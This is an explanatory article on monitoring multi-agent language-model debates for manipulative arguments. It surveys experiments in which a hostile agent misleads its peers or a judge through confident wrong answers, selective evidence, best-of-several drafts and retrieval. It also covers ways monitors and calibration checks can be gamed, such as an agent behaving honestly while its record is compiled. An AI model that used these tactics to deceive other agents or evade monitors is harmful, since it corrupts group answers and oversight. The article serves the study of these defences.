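# Detecting manipulative arguments in debates among language models

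## How language models debate and how one participant can mislead the rest

Multi-agent debate is a method for getting answers from language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Multiple agents, each a language model with its own instructions, exchange arguments over several rounds. Then a vote or a judge (a person or model that reads the debate) decides the answer. Some researchers turned to debate to get more accurate answers from ordinary models, hoping that agents would catch one another's mistakes. Others wanted a way to supervise models that know more than their supervisors, since someone who cannot answer a hard question alone may still be able to tell which of two opponents has the better case.

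Debate works only if good arguments tend to win. A participant can also win listeners over with a manipulative argument, one meant to change their answer by means other than good reasons. A monitor is a model or program that reads a debate to find such arguments, or the participant behind them, without trying to answer the question being debated. It could search the text for three patterns. The first is unsupported confidence, where a participant states more certainty than the reasons in the transcript warrant. The second is dismissed evidence, where a participant has seen relevant contrary evidence but leaves it unanswered or rejects it without a reason. The third is circular argument, where a participant uses the conclusion, perhaps reworded, as one of the reasons for it.

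### Two debaters before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the judged form of debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent trains to maximise its own chance of winning.

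"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two agents debating where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of attack and reply, not a full list of considerations. The hope is that an agent with a stronger objection would have used it.

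All of this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in such a game. Irving and colleagues claim that it is, but treat this as an open empirical question. They tested it with pictures of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole picture, and the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one that it had to name in advance. The judge was 59.4% accurate when shown six random pixels and 88.9% accurate when the debaters chose the six. When the liar did not have to name its digit in advance, accuracy after debate fell to 74.4%.

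That result is encouraging, but the debaters could only choose which pixels to show, not lie about them. A debater that uses words can also invent facts, feign certainty or argue in a circle, and the experiment did not test those tactics. Irving and colleagues also worried about the judge, since people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe.

Later experiments with language had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while listening to a single expert argue for one answer did not improve it. In one setting with model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. So debate can make a judge less accurate. Agarwal and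 Khanna (2025) studied this risk in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, using a set-up in which one agent gives the true answer to a question about a common misconception, another vigorously defends a falsehood, and a model of the same kind judges between them.

### Peers who answer, read one another and revise

The second set-up has no opposing sides. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer a question independently. They then showed each copy the others' answers and reasoning and asked it for an updated answer, repeating this step for a set number of rounds.

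In one transcript, two agents count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent reached a total of 225 by guessing. The other calculated 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595. After reading this, the first agent adopted the figure of 140 rubies but made an error with the emeralds and arrived at 560. It accepted 595 in the next round.

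Du and colleagues mostly ran three agents for two rounds. A single agent got 67.0% of arithmetic problems right, and the debating group got 81.8%. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 85.0%. Their agents usually converged on a common answer by themselves. Later versions of the method, such as the one in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), end with a majority vote.

Researchers disagree about how much of the gain comes from the discussion. In the arithmetic test, a vote without discussion reached only 69.0%, which favours debate. *Debate or Vote* (2025) examines voting and discussion separately on a wider set of tasks and attributes most of the improvement to the vote. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 72.1% for one agent to 76.9% for a vote alone. The discussion is where one agent can mislead another, so if it adds little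 accuracy on a given task, an operator accepts that risk for little benefit.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate before a judge as a method for supervising a stronger model, and debate among peers as a separate method for improving answers. A misleading debater before a judge has to persuade only the judge, but its opponent has a strong incentive to expose it. In a debate among peers, it has to sway enough votes, and no other participant is assigned to refute it.

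Models also tend to agree with their peers in a debate. Du and colleagues found their agents rather "agreeable", which they tentatively attributed to training on human feedback. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. Some debates settled on a wrong answer, which the agents then confidently affirmed.

### One hostile participant

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) put an adversary into a group of peers. Three agents debated for three rounds and then voted. The experimenters gave one agent a wrong answer, told it to convince the others, and reminded it after each round to hold its position. The questions came from four sets covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. Five models took part, ranging from GPT-4o to small open models.

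One of their debates asks why C and C++ programs are prone to buffer overflows, a fault in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The correct answer was that the standard functions do not check the length of strings. The adversary argued for a lack of "storage check in the external memory". An agent that had started with the correct answer switched to the adversary's option on the grounds that it was "more encompassing". The agent had no new fact about C when it switched and was applying a different standard for choosing between the options.

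Compared with debates among honest agents, the group's accuracy dropped by between 10% and almost 40%. Part of that loss occurs without any persuasion, because the adversary always votes for a wrong answer. Suppose each honest agent is right 80% of the time and errs independently. A majority vote of three honest agents is then right 89.6% of the time. If one of them is replaced by an agent that is always wrong, the majority is right only when both remaining honest agents are right, which happens 64% of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which probably makes the real effect smaller but does not eliminate it.

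A second measure in the study, the change in the vote's accuracy between the first round and the last with the adversary present throughout, comes closer to measuring persuasion. With GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by between 20 and 30 percentage points on each of the four question sets. With GPT-4o, the change ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of almost 9, and the model's agreement with the adversary fell over the rounds. The adversary did better when it drafted several arguments and a second model picked the most convincing one. This changed GPT-4o's result on the misconception questions from a gain of 2.6 points to a loss of 5.

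Simple remedies did not solve the problem. Amayuelas and colleagues ran debates of up to nine rounds and found that agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Larger groups scored higher overall but still lost accuracy from round to round. Warning the honest agents about a possible adversary helped most models but not all.

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report losses of the same size in *When collaboration fails* (*Scientific Reports*). They too placed a single adversarial agent in a debate, and it used coherent, confident and misleading arguments instead of the specially crafted inputs of older attacks. Accuracy fell by 10–40%, and agreement on wrong answers rose by more than 30%. Picking the best of several drafts made the attack stronger. So did retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before it writes, even when the documents were poor. Retrieved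 detail makes an argument look better supported, so a monitor that checks for missing support is less likely to flag it.

How badly a group suffers depends a great deal on the models in it. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of three agents on hard mathematics problems. When all three were copies of Llama-3.1-70B, 42% of the honest agents' answers were right after five rounds. The figure was 71% when an honest agent of a different model replaced one of the copies, and 22% when that same outside model was told to mislead the others. Its instructions were to commit to a wrong answer, give brief plausible reasoning and avoid hedging.

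GPT-4.1 held up much better in the same study. On problems that every honest agent answered correctly at the start, at least one of them later gave a wrong answer 8.7% of the time in a group with no hostile agent and 9.1% of the time when the group included a hostile copy of GPT-4.1.

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents were similarly steady in debates that mostly used GPT-4o. Even when three of five agents colluded on a wrong answer, the final answer flipped on 28.3% of the questions that the group otherwise got right, and only 3.3% of the honest agents that began with the right answer abandoned it. The colluders would have won every plain majority vote, but in these debates another model read the final responses and wrote the group's answer. Most of the damage seems to have come at that step. These results don't establish that newer models would be as steady,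 since attacks improve as well. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) describes an insider that does more harm than earlier attacks, though training the honest agents against such insiders largely removes its effect.

A group of models can also go wrong when none of them is trying to mislead the others. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers gave one of three honest agents a false fact. On a set of questions about ethics, accuracy for the model GLM-4.7-Flash fell by 15.8 points, to 71.9%. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* reports on three honest models that debated photographs of leaves. Grok-4.20 was among the less accurate of the three and changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, but another model cited Grok-4.20's reasoning 324 times as grounds for changing its own verdict.

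### An invented debate about a drug trial

The following debate and its numbers are invented. Four agents must decide whether a trial of 200 patients shows that a drug shortens recovery from an illness. Mean recovery took 7.1 days with the drug and 7.3 days with a placebo. The 95% interval for the difference, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from −0.9 to +0.5 days. The interval includes zero and even a slightly slower recovery on the drug, so the right answer is no, although the drug may still have a small benefit.

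Agent A answers yes. It writes that it is "98% sure" and that the trial "changes nothing". Its argument is circular, since it claims that the drug works because patients recover faster on it, and that they recover faster because the drug works. Agent B answers no and cites the two means, the interval and the number of patients. Agent C answers yes and accurately cites one subgroup of patients who recovered 1.1 days sooner on the drug. It omits the other eleven subgroups in the trial report, and among twelve subgroups, one can easily look good by chance. Agent D writes only "No. Read the trial."

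The vote is tied at two against two, so one agent changing its vote would decide it. Agent A's message contains all three patterns. Agent C's message contains none of them obviously, but it is probably more dangerous than Agent A's because the one fact it states is true. Agent D is right but gives no reasons.

### What a monitor can see

A monitor always has the transcript of everything the agents said to one another. It can find Agent A's loop from the transcript alone, but it can find what Agent C left out only if another agent mentions the eleven subgroups or the monitor also has the trial report.

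A monitor sometimes also has token probabilities, the numbers that a model assigns to each possible next word or piece of a word, which can serve as a rough sign of how sure the model was. Debate does not require them. The procedure of Du and colleagues needs only the text that a model returns, so it also runs on commercial models whose providers do not share the probabilities. Private reasoning is also only sometimes available. In the experiment of Nilayam and colleagues, the hostile agent wrote its reasoning in a block that the other agents never saw, but an operator cannot count on access to such a block when another company controls the agent.

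A monitor can't observe an agent's intentions. Agent A might have been told to deceive, been given a false document or misunderstood the statistics, and its message could be the same in each case. Researchers know which agent is hostile because they wrote its instructions, but an operator can at best estimate the probability that an agent is hostile. Nilayam and colleagues calculate how high that probability can go before adding an outside model does more harm than good. For the Llama group, the limit is about 98% when harm is measured by the share of changed answers that end up wrong. Measured by final accuracy, the limit is 59% (29/49), because an honest newcomer raises accuracy by 29 points and a hostile one lowers it by 20.

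### Counting hits and false alarms

A flag is a monitor's report that a message or participant looks manipulative. Suppose a monitor reads 100 messages, 10 manipulative and 90 honest, and flags 8 of the manipulative ones and 9 of the honest ones.

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of manipulative cases that the monitor flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that it wrongly flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The monitor raised 17 flags and 8 were correct, so its precision is 47%.

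Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of examined cases that are manipulative. If the same 10 manipulative messages were mixed with 990 honest ones, the same monitor would still catch 8, but it would also flag 99 honest messages, and its precision would fall to about 7%. Studies that make half of their test cases manipulative can therefore report a higher precision than any operator would see in ordinary use.

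Many monitors give each case a score for how suspicious it looks and leave the cut-off to the user. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random bad case gets a higher score than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two manipulative messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of one manipulative and one honest message, the manipulative message scores higher in all but the pair of 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC does not change with the base rate, so an operator cannot use it alone to work out how many flags will be false.

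## Manipulation, honest error and assigned advocacy

Calculating any of these rates requires first deciding which messages are manipulative and which are honest. This is difficult because a monitor may be responding to a false conclusion, a flawed argument or an intent to mislead, and any one of these can occur without the others.

The invented drug-trial debate shows that an agent's motives, the truth of its conclusion and the quality of its argument can vary separately. Suppose that Agent A is honest but has misunderstood the statistics, while Agent C's operator has told it to talk the others into answering yes. Agent A's conclusion is false and its argument is circular, but it isn't trying to mislead. Agent C is trying to mislead and its conclusion is also false, but what it writes about the subgroup is true, and its argument is faulty because of what it omits. Agent D has the right answer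 and innocent motives, but gives no argument. Even Agent B, which gives the correct answer and good evidence, could be hostile. If its operator had told it to mislead the group, and it wrongly believed that the drug worked, it would argue for no, and its message might look exactly the same.

An operator would want to correct Agent A, probably remove Agent C from the group, and only ask Agent D for its reasons.

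### Accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026), sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. The accounts differ on whether a model manipulates its listeners when it is instructed to argue for one side.

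In the strict sense, bypassing reason means changing what people do without their deliberating at all, as subliminal advertising supposedly does. Hardly any everyday manipulation does this, and neither does a written argument, since the judge reads and weighs it. In 2019, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defended a looser version, which defines manipulation as hidden influence. The usual objection is that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though their targets can hardly miss them.

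Other philosophers say manipulation requires only that the manipulator hide its intention. On that view, a debater isn't manipulating a judge who knows the debater was assigned a side. But the adversary in Amayuelas and colleagues' experiment would be manipulating its peers whenever they thought it was also trying to find the answer.

The trickery account extends the idea of deception. Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Her version suits debate well, because debaters influence one another mainly through real or apparent reasons. It covers an advocate that knowingly uses a faulty argument, but not one that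 makes the best honest case for its side. The political theorist Keith Dowding is stricter about persuasion in a democracy, and rules out appeals to reasons the persuader doesn't accept. Many assigned advocates would break that rule, including some that defend the right answer.

Supporters of the trickery account also disagree about which standards make a reason bad. If the manipulator's own standards apply, as Mills holds, a monitor has to know what the agent believed. If the standard is objective, a monitor could in principle work from the text and the evidence, but an honest agent that argues badly would nearly count as a manipulator.

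*Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account of manipulation the most influential and argues that it fails, partly because nagging and peer pressure don't seem to involve a trick. Michael Klenk offered an alternative in 2022, on which manipulators are negligent, meaning that they influence people without caring whether their method reveals any reasons to them. Some assigned advocates work in much this way, such as those whose developers don't check whether an argument is sound and pick whichever one a judge is most likely to accept.

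The pressure account places manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. In an example from Faden, Beauchamp and King, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the intimidated patient agrees to take it. A debater has little power to threaten a judge, so this account seldom applies to assigned advocacy. It fits more closely when an adversary among peers repeats its answer round after round, which resembles nagging. A majority can also pressure a lone dissenter without any member intending to.

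Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen both argue that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions defines manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence led someone to call it manipulative, and whether influence of that sort is a problem. This approach is practical for a monitor, which can look for circular arguments or unanswered evidence without a complete theory of manipulation.

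### Arguing an assigned side

An assignment determines which answer a debater defends, but not how. Debaters can cite real evidence or invent sources whether their assigned answer is right or wrong. If being assigned the wrong answer made a debater a manipulator, every two-sided debate with one correct answer would contain a manipulator, and a monitor could identify it only by working out which answer was correct.

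A judge who knows that each debater has to defend its side won't expect a balanced summary from either, and can expect each to supply what the other leaves out. In that setting, Agent C's message about one favourable subgroup would be ordinary advocacy. Among peers who are supposed to pool what they know, the same message is misleading, because the others may assume that Agent C has read the whole trial report and picked out what matters.

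The difficult case is a debater that knows its answer is false. It probably also knows that some step in its argument is weak, and if it presents that step as sound, the argument is manipulative by Mills's definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the view that trickery in games isn't wrong. If debate is a kind of game, that view might excuse the manipulation, but the manipulation would still have taken place, so the view doesn't help a monitor decide whether to raise a flag. An assignment gives a debater a motive to manipulate, but whether it does so depends on the arguments it uses.

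*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when assigned debaters become more persuasive. Two models debated questions about science-fiction stories, typically around 7,000 tokens long, that they could read but the judge could not. One defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Their instructions were nearly identical apart from the assigned answer. Each debate lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. For comparison, a single advocate argued with the judge without an opponent and defended the wrong answer half of the time.

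| Judge | No help | Single advocate | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

To make the debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues generated up to 16 drafts of an argument and had another model choose the one most likely to convince a judge. They then ran a tournament among 20 debaters built in this and similar ways. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the stronger debaters. As a result, judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. With a single advocate, however, judges became less accurate as the advocate became more persuasive. Persuasiveness by itself is therefore a poor sign of manipulation, since its effect on judges' accuracy depended on whether the advocate had an opponent.

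The debaters could also quote the story. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. This catches invented quotations, but a verified passage may not support the claim, and the next paragraph may contradict it. Agent C's subgroup figure would pass such a check.

The debaters in this experiment had an advantage over the judge because they had read the story, not because they could reason better. Later results seem more mixed, given the contrast between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 as judges. According to the summary in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, the model judge in Agarwal and Khanna's debates often chose the emotional falsehood over the calmly stated truth, with high confidence. Those debates lasted only one round, which left little room for rebuttal.

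### Honest agents that spread errors

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* studied debates in which no agent had instructions to mislead. The researchers formed ten different groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Some groups had three copies of one model, and others were mixed. The agents debated questions on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics for two rounds. The researchers compared each group's majority vote before and after the debate, using 100 questions from each set and five repetitions.

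On common-sense questions, all ten groups were less accurate after debating, by between 0.8 and 8.0 percentage points. On general knowledge, seven groups became less accurate. The largest loss was 12 points, from 40.0% to 28.0%, in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents. A group with one of each model gained 5.6 points on the same questions. On mathematics, six of the ten groups improved. Some of these changes are smaller than the variation between repetitions, but the common-sense losses were consistent across groups.

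Across the debates, agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when none of its peers shared it. The researchers told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. This didn't significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them.

An agent may change its answer because it read other agents' messages or because it had a second try, and the comparison with a first-round vote doesn't separate these effects. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) used two controls to separate them. Each group consisted of ten copies of one small open-weight model (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B). The agents answered hard arithmetic problems and multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic,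 then revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, each agent read its nine peers' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In one control the agents revised alone, and in the other they read reasoning about unrelated problems.

All three models scored lower after debating than after revising their answers alone, on both sets of questions. The gap ranged from 1.7 points, which could be due to chance, to 27.6 points for Ministral on arithmetic, where agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses.

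Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that up to 85.5% of agents adopted the most common answer among their peers, a figure that comes from Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice questions. They define this rate as the probability that an agent abandons its own reasoning for the most common peer answer. In two appendix tables on other groups, however, they count every agent whose answer matches, whether or not the agent changed it. They probably calculated the main figure the same way, in which case it is not the share of agents that changed their minds. Before the agents had read anything from one another, an average of 87.2% already agreed on their group's most common answer. When the peers' messages concerned unrelated multiple-choice questions, the rate was still about 25%, which is what chance would give with four options.

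Reading their peers made the Qwen agents agree more but did not make them more accurate. By the final round, 90.1% of agents agreed on one answer after debating, compared with 81.7% in the control, where agents revised alone. The debating groups were right on 60.7% of questions and the control groups on 66.7%.

Newer models may change their answers less often during debate. In a small test in the same study, Qwen3-8B-think, which reasons at length before it answers, changed at most 6.1% of its answers in any round. Debate raised its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions to 90.0%, from 86.0% for a vote without discussion.

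Honest debate also helped agents solve logic puzzles in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025). Each character in a puzzle is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either, and the agents have to work out who is who. The agents, usually in groups of three, discussed one character at a time. The share of puzzles that the group solved completely rose from 17.3% before the debate to 69.3% after it for puzzles with four characters, and from 3.3% to 36.0% for those with eight. None of the study's six controlled comparisons had the agents revise alone, so part of the gain may come from going through the puzzle again step by step.

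Even in these successful debates, agents that began in a wrong majority usually stayed wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of such cases, GPT-5-mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in only 3.6%. A monitor that flagged agents whose peers gave up right answers, or failed to correct wrong ones, would therefore flag many honest agents.

### Four ways to label a debate

Developers need labelled examples to test a monitor, and often to train it. The labels they choose limit what they can claim about the monitor.

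The simplest label is the assigned role, which marks an agent as hostile if the experimenters told it to mislead. It is the only one of the four labels compared here that directly concerns intention. Developers who use it can claim that their monitor detects agents following instructions like those in the experiment, but they can't assume that it does so by finding bad arguments. The hostile agent in Nilayam and colleagues' experiment was told not to hedge, so a monitor could do well on its messages just by looking for missing hedges. In two-sided debates like those of Khan and colleagues, both agents have assigned roles, and the only difference to label is which one is arguing for the wrong answer.

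When a question has a known answer, whether a participant answered correctly is an objective label. A monitor trained on this label can predict which participants are wrong, possibly by solving the question itself. This is useful, but it is the judge's task, and showing that a participant is wrong gives no evidence of manipulation. Every wrong answer in the *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* experiments came from an honest agent.

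In human fallacy annotation, people read the messages and mark the reasoning errors they find. The labels describe the argument itself, so they can apply to an agent that is honest or has the right answer. Developers can claim that their monitor finds the kinds of error the annotators marked, to the extent that the annotators agree with one another. The monitor has no examples of errors the annotators couldn't see, such as Agent C's omission if they read only the transcript.

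The last kind of label is a score that another model gives using a rubric, a written set of marking criteria. Wu and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-R1 rate the soundness of agents' reasoning from 1 to 4. Agents that responded sensibly to highly rated reasoning ended up correct more than 90% of the time, while the rate for those that did not was mostly below 55%. This suggests that the scores contain information about quality. But a model may also give higher marks to arguments whose conclusions it already accepts, and that alone would produce some of the link with correctness. From such labels, developers can claim only that their monitor agrees with the rating model. To claim more, they would have to compare a sample of the scores with careful human judgements.

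These labels apply to different agents in the drug-trial debate. The table uses the earlier assumptions that Agent A is honestly mistaken and Agent C has orders to mislead. The annotators see only the transcript, and the rubric scores are invented.

| Agent | Assigned role | Answer | Human annotation | Rubric score (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Honest | Wrong | Circular argument | 1 |
| B | Honest | Right | No fault | 4 |
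| C | Hostile | Wrong | No fault | 3 |
| D | Honest | Right | No fault | 1 |

The assigned-role label marks only Agent C as bad, and the human annotation marks only Agent A. The correctness label marks both. A rubric score of 1 marks Agents A and D, although Agent D is honest and right. A monitor that matched one of these labels perfectly would make mistakes when tested against any of the others.

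A careless test can hide this problem. Suppose that 20 of 100 messages come from hostile agents, all defending wrong answers, and that a monitor flags every message that defends a wrong answer. If the 80 honest messages are all right, the monitor has a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero. If 20 of the honest messages are wrong, it still catches every hostile one, but its false positive rate rises to 25% and its precision falls to 50%. To test whether a monitor can detect intent to mislead, experimenters should show it pairs of agents that defend the same wrong answer, one because it was instructed to and the other by mistake. If the monitor flags both equally often, it is not detecting intent.

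## Confidence without support

A check for unsupported confidence compares how certain a message sounds with how good its reasons are. It can run without the labels described above, because it doesn't require knowing an agent's instructions or the right answer. Both certainty and the quality of reasons are hard to measure, and researchers use the word "confidence" for several different things.

### Wording, stated numbers, token probabilities and support

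An agent can sound certain by writing "clearly" or "without doubt", or by making a flat statement with no hedge, such as Agent D's "No. Read the trial." It can also state a probability, such as Agent A's "98% sure", usually because its instructions ask for one. Agents can choose both their words and their numbers freely, so a hostile agent can claim whatever certainty suits it.

A model calculates token probabilities as it writes. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, compute a score from the tokens in the final answer. They multiply the probabilities of the n tokens and take the nth root, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the product is 0.54 and the score is its square root, about 0.73.

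The token probability of an answer measures how predictable it was given everything the model had already written. After three paragraphs arguing for "yes", "yes" is a likely next word even if the paragraphs were nonsense. A model told to defend a false answer may therefore give that answer with high probability.

Support is what the transcript contains in favour of a claim, such as data, a calculation or a source that others can look up. An agent can be highly confident by every other measure and offer no support. The agent may still be right, as an experienced doctor can be about a rash she recognises at a glance.

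### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. A perfectly calibrated agent satisfies

P(right | stated confidence = c) = c

for every value of c that it uses. Of all the answers to which it gives 80%, for example, 80% are right.

Suppose an agent answers 20 questions. It states 90% confidence in ten answers and 60% in the other ten, and gets six right in each group. Its 60% answers are well calibrated, but its 90% answers overstate its accuracy by 30 percentage points. A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the answers. Here it is (10/20) × 0.30 + (10/20) × 0 = 0.15.

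Calibration is measured over many answers, so a monitor can't judge it from a single message. One wrong answer at 98% confidence proves little about Agent A, since even a calibrated agent would get about one in 50 such answers wrong. Calibration also doesn't depend on giving reasons. An agent could write only "yes, 98%" or "no, 98%" and be perfectly calibrated if it is right 98% of the time.

Developers can correct an agent's confidence scores if they have a record of its past scores and whether its answers were right. Lin and Hooi had their models answer a separate set of questions with known answers, then tried several corrections. Histogram binning groups past answers by score and replaces each score with its group's actual accuracy, so the 90% given by the agent in the example would become 60%. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, σ(As + B), to the record, where s is the raw score and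 A and B are constants. Temperature scaling applies only to token probabilities. It divides the model's internal scores for the possible next tokens by a constant, and a constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme.

All of these corrections depend on the agent behaving as it did before. A hostile agent could answer honestly while developers compile its record, then later claim 98% confidence in a false statement.

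Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, train the agents themselves to state accurate numbers. Apart from a scaling factor, the reward for each answer is

z log(w) + (1 − z) log(1 − w)

where w is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Take an agent that is right 60% of the time. If it says 60%, its average reward is −0.67, and if it says 90%, its average reward is −0.98. It does best by reporting its true accuracy. This works for agents that the operator trains, which a hostile outsider is not.

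### The gap between certainty and support

Unsupported confidence is the amount by which a message's certainty exceeds its support. Support has no natural unit, but one simple choice is to put both on a scale of probability:

gap = max(0, c − s)

Here c is the certainty the message expresses, and s is the probability a careful reader would assign to the claim based only on the available reasons. On a yes-or-no question with no reasons either way, s is 0.5.

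Agent A says it is 98% sure that the trial shows a benefit. Its argument is circular, so s stays at 0.5 and the gap is 0.48. Agent D gives no number, but suppose a reader rates the confidence of its blunt "No" at 0.90. It gives no reasons either, so its gap is 0.40. The check gives the two agents similar gaps even though Agent A is wrong and Agent D is right.

The result changes if the reader may use the whole transcript, including Agent B's figures and confidence interval. Suppose the figures and interval leave the reader 95% sure that the answer is no.

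| Agent | Certainty | Support in its own message | Gap | Support in the whole transcript | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ("yes") | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| D ("no") | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0 |

Counting the whole transcript clears Agent D and makes Agent A look much worse. But the reader has then used Agent B's evidence to work out the answer, which is the judge's job. If Agent B had made a persuasive mistake, the same method would have cleared anyone who repeated it. Counting only an agent's own words avoids this problem but also flags honest agents that are merely terse. An operator using that version could ask a flagged agent for its reasons, which an honest agent can give with little effort.

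Neither version helps much in detecting Agent C. If Agent C expresses a certainty of 0.70, and its true statement about one subgroup would also bring a reader who saw nothing else to 0.70, then its gap is zero when judged by its own message.

### Checking a message step by step

A program that measures this gap first has to split each message into separate claims. It can miss claims that are only implied. Agent A's "changes nothing" is a claim about the trial, but it only makes sense together with the claim that the drug works. Agent D's "Read the trial" is an instruction, but it implies that the trial supports the answer no. The program can also drop a hedge, turning "the drug may help some patients" into "the drug helps patients", and then report a gap that isn't in the agent's message.

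The program then rates how certain each claim sounds. A stated percentage is easy to read, but words are harder to rate because people disagree about how likely "probably" is, and because a plain sentence may express complete certainty or just ordinary style. Most people who write "the trial had 200 patients" aren't claiming complete certainty. A hostile agent can also write "70%" and use forceful language around it, so the program has to choose which to count.

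The next step is to search for a reason or a source. A program that looks for words like "because" will count Agent A's circular argument as supported, since the argument is full of them. A stricter program may flag common knowledge as unsupported, or miss a reason that the agent gave two rounds earlier. Honest messages often contain less support as a debate goes on, because peers who already agree on a fact don't need to argue for it again.

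If the message names a source, the program tries to verify it. Even a verified quote may not support the claim. Properly checking Agent C's figure would require the trial report. Without it, the program can only record the claim as unverified, so an honest agent that cites a study from memory gets the same result as one that made the study up.

Finally, the program scores the support and subtracts it from the certainty. A model usually has to score the support, which carries the same risk of bias as any rubric score. The operator must also choose how large a gap triggers a flag. In the version that counts only the agents' own words, a limit of 0.45 would flag Agent A but not Agent D, though a slightly different rating of Agent D's tone would get it flagged too.

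Errors build up over these steps. If each of the five were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all five would be right for only 59% of claims. This is a rough illustration, because in practice some errors would cancel out and others wouldn't affect the final flag, but it shows why testing one step is a poor way to judge the whole check.

### Overconfidence in honest debaters

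Measuring the gap, even perfectly, would help to find hostile agents only if honest agents rarely had a large one. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) measured how confident debaters become when nobody has told them to deceive. The study ran 60 debates between different models, drawn from a pool of ten that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini. The models argued assigned sides of six policy motions, giving an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, each model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning and explained its reasoning.

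Only one side can win, so the two debaters' bets on their own chances should add up to 100% and average 50%, however good or bad the debaters are. Prasad and Nguyen could therefore measure overconfidence without knowing who had won. They needed a measure like this because the models they used as judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

The average bet rose from 72.9%, before either side had seen the other's case, to 83.3% after the final speech. In 61.7% of these debates, both sides ended above 75%. In three further sets of 60 debates, each model faced a copy of itself.

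| Setting | Opening bet | Closing bet |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Copies, told that they were equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies, told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Copies that could see each other's bets | 63.5% | 74.2% |

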